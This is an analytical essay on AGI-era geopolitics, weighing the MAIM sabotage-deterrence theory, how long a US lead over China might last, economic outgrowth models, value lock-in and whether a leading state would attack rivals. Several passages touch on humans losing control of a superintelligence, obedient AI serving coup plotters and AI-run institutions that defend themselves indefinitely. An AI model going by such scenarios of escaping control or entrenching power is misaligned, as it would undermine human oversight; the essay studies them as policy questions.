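China's fear would depend more on the gap between the two countries' AI systems than on how good the American ones were. If Chinese AI stayed close behind, an American superintelligence would not give the United States much power over China. Wildeford and Delaney think a wide gap is far from certain, because China was only about six months behind from 2022 to 2025 and might steal what it could not build. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. They have a point, because the same delay leaves a country further behind when progress is faster. If AI research ran at twenty times its normal speed, a country six months behind would be missing ten years of ordinary progress.

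A sudden jump in AI progress might also be over before China could notice and act. IAPS concludes that China would have a reason and an opportunity to interfere if the decisive improvement took months to years.

China's leaders would then have to believe what was happening. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This would make them careless about losing control of AI, but also less likely to start a preventive war. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert to the danger as American ones. That may be true, but a president considering an attack on a nuclear power needs more than an analyst's warning, and spies who learn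 what a laboratory is doing still can't report what its work will lead to.

If nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, as Fearon argues, China has much less reason to fear conquest. It could still fear that the Americans would lose control of their superintelligence. A secure nuclear arsenal wouldn't protect China against that, because the threat of retaliation restrains the American government only while that government controls the system. This fear gives China a reason to want the project stopped even if it trusts American intentions. The fear might also lead to cooperation more easily than the fear of conquest, since the Americans would be in the same danger.

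### Would China attack?

The best reasons to expect China to act are that the commitment problem would prevent it from relying on American promises, and that its rulers would probably accept large risks to stay in power. But any sabotage could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy published in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination, which might never happen, to the risk of starting a nuclear war. A less dangerous alternative would be to keep stealing and copying American work and hope that the gap stays small.

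Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. This seems right for most of the period before AGI. Training a model kills nobody, and the same computers might soon be used to design medicines. A leader who ordered an attack would have to persuade generals, allies and citizens that a rival's computing work had put the country in mortal danger, and they might reasonably ask why the attack could not wait a month.

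But Rendall and colleagues think the calculation could change if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. A state might then risk nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes, and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A government can accept a serious risk of war without attacking, and will usually try other measures first. It is also unclear how a state would detect a rival's intelligence explosion. It would take place inside computers, and the leading state would have reason to hide it if it feared sabotage. The state behind might have to rely on stolen documents, intercepted messages or a sudden run of discoveries that no human team could have made.

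To deter a rival from crossing a line, a state has to say where the line is and be able to tell when the rival has crossed it. Writing for MIRI, Abecassis argues that MAIM meets neither condition. Progress towards automated research is gradual, so a leader could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be under way, because AI engineers now rely so much on AI systems to write their code. If so, the shift from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them has begun, and no government has said where it would draw the line.

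A developer also can't easily avoid the dangerous capability while working on a useful one. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers themselves struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they often make a model much more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. Abecassis also worries that drawing the line at fully automated research would be too late, because a rival might have very little time to respond between the start of such research and a decisive advantage. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, also doubts that rivals can observe AI progress well enough for MAIM to work.

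Defenders of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will lead states to open their data centres to inspection. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state that is behind needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it can't get them without first making a believable threat. It could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail on a scale that states have good reason to resist.

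Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have hinted that they would answer a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They add that states can explain what worries them as AI develops, and that a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning. On speed, they point out that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, rather than days.

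The example of the power grid is weaker than it looks. Few governments would gain much by cutting off America's electricity in peacetime, so vague threats have had little to prevent. A state in an AI race would gain something valuable from every step forward, and would keep testing how far it could go. Sabotage is also hard to use as a warning. An attack that the follower can deny might look like a technical fault or another country's work, in which case it warns nobody. If the follower makes sure that the leader understands the message, it gives up the deniability that made sabotage less dangerous than an open strike.

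Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that their critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it and forces that can survive it and hit back, and found that MAIM lacked or might lack each one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages its rival's project before the project succeeds, and the risk of losing the project can deter the rival whether or not it knows who would be responsible. This answers part of the objection, but the rival could still retaliate against the sabotage, and fear of retaliation is one of the main reasons to doubt that the state falling behind would act.

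By April 2025, Abecassis observed, governments had imposed export controls but had not openly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI. He did not know why, and asked what would have to change before they did. Governments may not yet have thought superintelligence was near, in which case their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do later. Or they may have considered sabotage and decided that it would be too dangerous or too easy to undo.

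### Would the United States back down?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's commentary on MAIM, raises perhaps the hardest problem for the theory. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, it argues that stopping an AI project is about as bad for a state as having a rival sabotage it, since the state loses the project either way. If so, the leader has little to lose by carrying on and seeing whether the sabotage works.

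A simple calculation shows how serious this is. Suppose that completing the project is worth V to the leader and that sabotage will ruin it with probability q. If it does, the leader also suffers further damage F, for example from attacks on other targets. Stopping voluntarily is worth S. If we ignore what the project costs to run, the leader does better to stop only if:

S > (1 − q)V − qF

Suppose V is 100 and q is 0.8, so sabotage usually succeeds. If the follower threatens only the project and offers nothing in return for stopping, F and S are both zero. Carrying on is then worth 20 and stopping is worth nothing. The leader will carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed, and MAIM cannot guarantee that. With q still at 0.8, the leader stops if F is more than 25 or S is more than 20.

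A follower could raise F by threatening targets outside the AI programme. Abecassis expects MAIM to develop in this direction, and regards this as a shift from deterrence by denial (making sure that a rival's project fails) to deterrence by punishment (making the rival suffer for attempting it). Deterrence by punishment is more likely to escalate. If the leader has nuclear weapons, a punishment severe enough to outweigh the prize of world dominance might also be severe enough to start the war that both sides fear.

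It would be safer to raise S, so that the leader gains something by stopping. The most valuable thing China could offer is a matching limit on its own AI. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept such a limit, and that the United States would then be much more willing to slow down. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the sabotage would look like an attempt to win. The leader would also find stopping more attractive if it feared losing control of its AI, because completing the project would be worth less to it.

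American politics could make it easier or harder for a president to slow AI development under a Chinese threat. The public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a president might save face by saying the country was slowing down for its own safety. But IAPS also warns that hawks might treat any concession as surrender. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington could decide that China was bluffing. The United States might also think it could protect its AI programme well enough to continue, for example by moving the work underground or spreading it across many sites.

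Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if the leader refused to stop. The leader would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. It might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for fully automated research. If it strengthened its defences and ignored every warning and offer to negotiate, its rivals would at least know it was seeking dominance and could decide how to respond.

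China could mistake the defence of data centres for preparation for a bid for world power, when a company might be defending them only because somebody could attack them. After the Iranian strikes, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence, as Kahn reported. Beijing could misread even a precaution against Iranian drones, particularly if companies took the same precaution at home. It might then decide to attack before the defences were ready.

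The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be a form of self-defence. They expect opinion to change once governments understand the stakes, and argue that mutual assured destruction would also have seemed absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but a crisis could come first. If the United States still regarded training a model as ordinary business when China attacked, Americans would see an unprovoked attack on their country, and their president would be under great pressure to treat it as one.

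### When the threat of sabotage might keep the peace

Espionage during the approach to AGI is close to certain, and some covert sabotage seems likely. A deliberate strike on data centres inside a nuclear-armed country seems unlikely unless the two countries are already at war or the state that is behind has strong evidence of an intelligence explosion. The threat of sabotage could prevent a war only under several conditions that do not obviously hold now.

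For deterrence to work, the line that a rival must not cross would have to come early and be easy to see. Abecassis suggests that MIRI would prefer to draw it at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, long before AI could automate its own development. Factories and large data centres are much easier to monitor than the abilities of a model. If a rival crossed such a line, the state that was behind would have time to protest, negotiate and try limited measures before it faced a decisive disadvantage. However, states would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI while the danger still seemed remote.

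A small attack would also have to cause a useful delay without looking like the start of a larger one. That is easier if the data centres that train advanced AI are away from cities and do no other important work. The sites that Iran hit served both banks and the military. If a data centre also helped to run early-warning systems or command nuclear forces, an attack meant to slow AI research could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. Keeping military systems out of the data centres that train AI would therefore reduce the danger, even if neither government accepted the rest of MAIM.

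For MAIM to work, both programmes would have to stay vulnerable. If the leader was a year from moving its AI work out of reach, the follower would have the usual motive for preventive war. IAPS points out that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want the United States to stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that China could monitor the American programme and would not have to use missiles. But weaker security would also help thieves, including states and criminals with no interest in a stable balance. Frelinger and Mueller propose nearly the opposite, deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience would make an attack less worthwhile, but it could alarm a follower if it came suddenly or on one side only.

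Finally, the leader would have to believe that stopping would end the sabotage, and the follower would have to believe that the leader had really stopped. Without some means of checking, the leader might continue in secret, and the follower might keep attacking out of suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to set up inspections, and that these will gradually replace spying and sabotage. It would be best to begin well before either country was close to superintelligence, but if Rendall and colleagues are right about how policymakers think, they are least likely to see the need at that stage.

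## How long would a lead last, and what would make it permanent?

A country that is behind in AI has little reason to risk sabotage if it expects to catch up within months, but waiting looks much worse if it expects the gap to keep growing. China has usually been less than a year behind the United States. Even a short lead could matter a great deal, though, if it grew or if the leader turned it into wealth and military power before its rivals responded.

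### How far ahead the leader is now

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also lag behind closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the best open-weight model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A country with the computers to run open-weight models need not be further behind than this. But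 companies could stop releasing them, and a government that thought AGI was near might order them to stop.

The length of a lead also depends on how researchers measure it. The four-month figure is the time since a closed model first matched the open model's score. The same gap is 8 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in another index. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

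Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models badly. None of these figures include laboratories' unreleased models. The American lead is probably between four months and a little over a year.

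### What would widen or erode it

AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead fastest. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses estimates by Eth and Davidson that better software has recently helped as much as doubling computing power about every six months. If AI automated the research, the doubling time might fall to one or two months. A country with more chips could run more of these automated researchers and more experiments, then use the income from selling AI services to buy still more chips. Pruet and colleagues observe that a model's skills in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together. If this continues, the developer that reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many others first.

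Theft shortens a lead, and so do many legal kinds of copying. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing per question. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model whose owner sells access to it. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Matching an old result also gets cheaper over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the world's best models within a year.

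Some of these leaks might stop if AI took over the research. One participant in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that no human would then know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and that a company could prevent leaks by its AI systems more easily than leaks by a whole industry of people. This is plausible for research methods but less convincing for the models, which would still be files on computers that people build and maintain. Selling AI services abroad would also give rivals something to study.

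### What a six-month lead could become

Suppose one country is six months ahead when AI makes research ten times as fast. The lead a year later depends on who gets the speed-up and when, as the table shows.

| Who gets the tenfold speed-up | Gap, measured in research at today's speed | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's position on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 6 months | 6 months |
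| Both at the same moment | 6 months | About 18 days |
| The leader now, the follower six months later | 5 years | 6 months |
| The leader alone | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |

If only the leader speeds up, it makes ten months of progress every month while the follower makes one. A six-month lead then grows by nine months of research each month, reaching 6 + 9 × 12 = 114 months after a year. If both countries speed up at once, perhaps because the method leaks immediately, the follower can cover the original six-month gap in less than three weeks, and the lead is hardly worth fighting over.

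If nothing leaks, the follower might speed up only when it reaches the same level as the leader did, six months later. The lead in calendar time, which is how Epoch AI measures it, would then be the same as it is today. Yet the leader would have five years' worth of discoveries that its rival lacked. Whether this threatened the rival would depend on what the discoveries were, but a government that relied on the usual measurements could badly underestimate the danger.

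Theft would close the gap only briefly if the thief had fewer chips. Suppose the follower steals the leader's latest model but has only enough computing power to speed up its research fivefold. The two countries are level on the day of the theft, and six months later the leader is two and a half years ahead again.

The example leaves out limits on the speed-up. Experiments use scarce computing power, and the easiest improvements may run out. If the leader's progress slowed while the follower's continued, even a gap of several years could close. The leader would therefore need to use its lead to gain something more durable, such as factories, weapons or control of resources.

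### From a better model to lasting power

The leader would first need enough computers to put many copies of its model to work. Existing data centres could run some copies immediately. Sytsma puts the building time at 1.25 to 5.5 years for a new data centre and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a new chip factory. Faster research would not speed up construction by the same amount, because builders would still need permits, power lines and specialised machines. Rivals could see much of the construction by satellite.

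The government would also need access to those computers, many of which belong to companies. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to redirect its computing power to a national purpose after deciding to do so. A country with more chips might respond more slowly in a crisis than one whose computing was already closely tied to its armed forces.

Armed forces then have to use what the model produces. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the forces assimilate it. A new aircraft or missile needs a budget, a factory, tests and trained crews. Software needs much less, and a cyberattack might need only a few skilled people, so the leading country could gain an advantage through software before its rivals noticed.

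A country that rushes to develop AI could also lose its lead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between the sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use. If AI systems often cause expensive accidents, a country that adopts them later but manages them better could overtake the one that won the sprint. Jackson illustrates this possibility with hypothetical scenarios. The possibility would do little to reassure a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage before the accidents added up.

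Over a longer period, faster economic growth could make the leader dominant without any threat of force. Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the idea that AGI would let a country turn output into more workers, in the form of computers and robots, which would then produce more output. In its simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

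Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose the leader's economy has a size of 60, everyone else's has a size of 40, and k is such that they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. The leader's share of output is about 69% after ten years and about 86% after fifteen. Its output under the formula becomes infinite soon afterwards, so the formula can't hold for long, but it shows how a modest advantage could grow without any difference in technology.

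Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so in this model the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought estimates that a rise comparable to Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

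The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems might help German companies build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more. To prevent this, a government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

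Sytsma tests similar ideas in simulations of two competing blocs. If we leave out the effects of wider use and more hardware, the gap in the quality of their AI changes roughly as:

gap after t years = gap at the start × e^(λt)

Sytsma measures the gap on a logarithmic scale. When λ is negative, copying outpaces the leader's advantages and the gap shrinks. It halves every 2.3 years at the lowest value he uses, −0.3. When λ is positive, better AI helps the leader pull further ahead, and the gap doubles every 1.4 years at the highest value, 0.5.

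With a six-month head start, the two blocs converged in about a fifth of the simulations. In roughly half, the leader's income was 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so better AI reinforced the leader's advantage from the start in five-eighths of the simulations. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly, and it leaves out alliances and political responses.

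Comparing the simulations with one another is more informative. About 96% of those that reached a hundredfold gap had a positive λ, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. Sytsma also let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and other hardware once the leader's income was five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases when λ was negative, but in only 6% when it was positive. A follower therefore has good reason to find out early whether its rival's AI is speeding up research, but it may have to decide what to do before it knows.

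Even an enormous economic lead might not last for ever. Once the leader ran out of new technologies, others could copy the old ones and catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could stay richer than everyone else even after they had copied all its technology. That would require a great deal of industry in space, and rivals could see it being built and try to stop it. If the leader could destroy its rivals' nuclear deterrents, it would remove their best protection sooner.

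### Who could stand in the way

Allies might also resist a leading state that tried to outgrow its rivals. The leader would probably need them, and some of them control things it can't easily replace. Forethought gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If the United States stopped trading with the rest of the world, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows.

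Allies would also have to consider whether they would be left behind next. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. A shared commitment to democracy, or some reliable promise, could hold the group together. So could a single government, which is one reason a country might find the strategy easier than an alliance would.

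At home, exporters would lobby against restrictions on sales, courts might block them, and voters might object to making other democracies poorer. Forethought thinks these obstacles would be much weaker if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government. A single company could also try to become dominant. If it owned $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, and their number doubled every month, after nine months it would own more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would have strong security reasons to intervene.

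### How the period could end

The transition period could end with one state dominant, a stable balance among several states, or a binding agreement. A dominant state might create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one supreme decision-maker. But the decision-maker could also be a democratic world government or an AI system, and states could set up either by agreement.

A balance of power could last if AI spread quickly or if each state could still protect itself when it was behind. Patell and Guest note that adversaries might expect even a decisive American advantage to be temporary, because they would catch up in AI or find another source of strength. In the least dramatic scenario in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), AI progress slows, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope without much difficulty. The balance might then change surprisingly little.

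A binding agreement would need some way to stop a member from leaving once it became stronger. AGI might make this easier. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions change because their leaders die, their successors want different things and their subjects rebel. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its original goals, correct any errors that crept into the copies and consult them whenever it had to interpret its rules. The argument assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible for systems this powerful.

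The same methods could preserve a dictatorship. *What is lock-in?* includes Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change. The values do not have to be good. An agreement could lock in the mistakes of the people who wrote it, and a balance among several states could leave each free to oppress its own citizens. A coup would remove many of the domestic obstacles to one state's dominance, so the people most likely to outgrow the rest of the world might be those who had already escaped control at home.

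## Would the leading state use force to keep its lead?

Once one state has AGI, its government must decide how to respond to rivals still trying to build it. The United States faced a similar decision about the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and chose not to use force. In May 2025 Burdette and Demelash examined whether a state with AGI would make the same choice. They set aside the technical questions, assumed rapid progress would continue, and asked whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or deny them to others.

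From their three scenarios, they judged war improbable, but more likely as an attempt to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. The working paper compares preventive wars, while another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks. The difference matters because a leading state might attack a rival's data centres without intending to start a war.

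### What a government would weigh

Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that affect how strongly a state is tempted to attack. One is the shift in power it expects. The temptation is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think this will happen quickly and that whoever develops and adopts AGI first will stay ahead. Clark (2025), who quotes the study at length in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, explains that slow adoption would lower the risk, because a state that was behind would have time to catch up if AGI took many years to change economies and armed forces.

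The leading state's decision would also depend on how well each preventive strategy would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He was discussing threats against whichever state is ahead, but the point applies equally to a leader attacking a follower. A leader with AGI might have much better cyberweapons, but it would still have to find the right computers to attack.

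The choice of strategy also depends on the downsides of each, including the damage from retaliation, and on whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, along with actual fighting. A government that expects either one has less to lose by fighting early than a government that could let its rival grow strong and still expect to be left alone.

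In the most dangerous case, according to a passage that Clark quotes, leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought that AGI would irrevocably put them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. A government would have to believe four things at once: that the shift is permanent, that the enemy is implacable, that an attack would work, and that the war would stay limited. If each belief had a 50% chance and were independent of the others, a government would hold all four about 6% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a frightened government that holds one of these beliefs may be more likely to adopt the others. But the need for all four is still a good reason to think that war is improbable.

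### Why the leader might be more likely to attack

The passage about the iron dice fits a follower better than a leader. A state that loses its AGI monopoly has to live with an equal, which is unpleasant but does not put it at anyone's mercy. If the leader is nevertheless more likely to attack, the other variables probably explain why, since its attack would be more likely to succeed and it might expect to suffer less from retaliation.

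The leader would also know more about what AGI can do than a follower that attacks before anyone has it. The follower would be gambling on a forecast, while the leader could more easily judge from its own system what a rival would gain from a similar one. That knowledge could make the leader more willing to use force, or less willing if AGI turned out to be disappointing.

Clark sums up the danger by writing that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes the technology is immensely powerful. This combines two points from Burdette and Demelash. Their remarks about leaders' beliefs could apply to either side, and their comparison between preserving a monopoly and preventing one is a separate judgement.

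The comparison also leaves open how much more likely a war to preserve a monopoly is than a war to prevent one. A war to preserve a monopoly can only happen if a monopoly arises, and it may not, since rivals might reach AGI within weeks of each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one state gets a real monopoly and a 1% chance of a war to prevent one. A war to preserve a monopoly would then be more likely overall only if a state with a monopoly would start such a war more than 3.3% of the time. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the months after a clear monopoly appears could be several times as dangerous as their overall estimate suggests.

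### The bargaining model applied to a leader

The bargaining model gives a reason to take their comparison seriously. Here the leader is the declining state, because its advantage will shrink when others get AGI. As before, p is its chance of winning a war today, c is the cost of war per period, s is the coming fall in its chance of winning, and the discount factor d is 0.9.

Suppose AGI has given the leader a 90% chance of victory, and war would bring losses of 0.1 per period. War is then worth (0.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or 8. Peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × (0.8 − s), where s is the expected fall in the leader's chance of victory. This is less than 8 once s exceeds about 0.02, so the leader would prefer war if it expected its chance of victory to fall from 90% to just under 88%. An evenly matched state with the same losses from war would accept a fall about three times as large before preferring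 war.

The leader's threshold is low because its rival has so little to offer. For any values of p and c that make fighting worth considering, the threshold is:

s = (1 − d)(1 − (p − c))/d

The leader could get p − c by force in each period, so the rival could add at most 1 − (p − c) through concessions before power shifts. If the leader could take 0.8 of the benefits by force, concessions could add only 0.2. An evenly matched state could take 0.4 by force, which leaves its rival 0.6 to compensate it for its coming decline.

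These thresholds apply if the rival keeps everything it can once it is stronger. They are much higher if the rival instead leaves the leader as much as it could credibly promise. The table gives both sets, assuming that the two states would suffer equally from a war and that the worst possible peace is worth zero.

| Situation | p | c | Loss that justifies war if the rival later keeps all it can | Loss that justifies war if the rival later leaves all it credibly can |
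|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched states | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Monopoly, little retaliation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Monopoly, moderate retaliation | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Monopoly, nuclear retaliation | 0.9 | 0.85 | None is enough | None is enough |

On the more generous assumption, a leader that faces little retaliation is only slightly more inclined to fight than an evenly matched state, with a threshold of 0.22 rather than 0.27. Being ahead makes a large difference only if the leader expects the rival to impose harsh terms later. But if the rival's AGI ended the leader's monopoly and brought the leader's chance of victory back to 50%, s would be 0.4, which is enough for war under either assumption if retaliation would be slight. If retaliation would be moderate, the leader fights only if it expects harsh terms.

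In the last row the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so war is worth only 0.5 to the leader. The rival can offer it 1 in the first period alone, so the leader keeps the peace however much power it expects to lose. As with a follower, this conclusion fails if the leader thinks subjugation would be worse than getting nothing. If its payoff could fall below zero, it would fight over a loss of about 0.11. But a leader has less reason than a follower to worry about subjugation, unless it expects the newcomer to overtake and then dominate it.

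Burdette and Demelash's second finding therefore depends heavily on how the dispute about nuclear deterrence is resolved. If Fearon is right that AGI cannot defeat a second-strike capability, a leader facing a nuclear rival belongs in the last row of the table, and its high chance of winning on the battlefield hardly matters. A leader facing a rival without nuclear weapons could be in the second row, so an AGI monopoly might be more dangerous for middle-sized countries with their own AI programmes than for China or the United States.

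### How a dispute over a monopoly could escalate

A state with a monopoly would probably start with demands. It might tell its rivals to stop training advanced models and threaten to cut off their chips or trade if they refused. Such coercion works only if the rival decides to obey. Sabotage does not depend on the rival's decision, because it damages the AI programme directly, usually in secret. In an open war, the leader cannot deny using force, and its rival fights back.

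In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a "monopoly strategy", in which one project secures sole control of advanced AI. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project, and they expect states to break AI treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. A leading state that agreed on both points would expect a request without a threat to fail, so it would attach a threat to its first demand.

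The rival would have reasons to refuse. If it stopped, it would depend on the leader's goodwill for as long as the monopoly lasted, and the demand itself would be evidence of how the leader meant to use its power. The rival might therefore promise to stop but continue in secret, which would let it avoid punishment for a while and still catch up.

A rival that had stopped trying to build AGI would find it hard to prove. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is still working in secret, and its spies would find a hidden programme 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the leader should still put the chance of a hidden programme at about 31%. A leader that thought one more AGI would end its dominance might not accept that risk. It could demand inspections, which the rival might reject because they would also reveal military targets.

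The leader might next try sabotage, and the model shows why this could tempt a government that would never choose war. Suppose the leader gets 0.8 of the benefits in each period of its monopoly and 0.5 in each period afterwards, and its rival is about to reach AGI. Sabotage that delays the rival by three periods raises the leader's total payoff in today's terms by about 0.73, from 5.3 to about 6. If the sabotage leads to a nuclear war with c at 0.85, the payoff falls to 0.5. Ignoring the other downsides of sabotage, the leader gains on average if the chance of such a war is below about 13%.

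Sabotage would only buy a temporary delay, and the leading state would face the same choice again when it ended. If each round of sabotage had a 10% chance of leading to war, four rounds would have a 34% chance, even though each could look like a reasonable risk on its own. For a nuclear-armed state, repeated sabotage seems a more plausible route to war than a deliberate decision to start one.

Sabotage might start a war in several ways. The rival might retaliate against the leader's own data centres, or mistake an intrusion into its computers for the start of a disarming strike. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. Neither side would then back down, because only the leader would know that those forces didn't work. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a weaker state that was losing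 ground might let AI systems decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. That could make its retaliation more certain, but it would leave less opportunity to correct a mistake.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give a little evidence about how officials might behave under this kind of pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercises, in which participants recommended how the United States government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of what they recommend. But the usual procedures give sceptical generals and diplomats a chance to object, so a government that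 skipped them would be more likely to act on a mistaken belief about its rival.

### Why a leader might hold back

A leading state that expects its advantage to compound may prefer to wait until its rivals can no longer compete. If its AI is improving faster than its rival's, its chance of winning a war is rising, and in the model a state whose power is growing has no motive for preventive war. A leader would be most tempted to attack if it believed both that AGI is extremely powerful and that others will soon copy it. These beliefs are compatible, since a powerful technology can also be easy to steal, but many people who believe AGI will be extremely powerful expect a small lead to grow.

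This complicates Burdette and Demelash's point about lasting advantages. A follower that thinks the first state to get AGI will stay ahead has a strong reason to attack early. A leader that thinks the same has less reason to attack, unless it fears that a rival with its own AGI could still overtake it.

As Bas and Coe's model implies, a leader also loses little by waiting while its rival is far from success. But by the time its spies were sure that the rival was close, the rival might already have succeeded.

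The leading government might also fail to notice that it had a monopoly on AGI. The first AGI will probably belong to a company, whose engineers might disagree about whether the system counts as AGI. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, how much time participants thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. A president whose advisers gave conflicting definitions could spend months of a short monopoly deciding whether the country had AGI.

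The rival might assume that the government had known from the start. Patell and Guest point out that foreign states may believe American companies and the American government are closer than they are. They cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The links are also growing. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A rival that saw a company's breakthrough as a government weapon might prepare for threats that the American government had not considered making.

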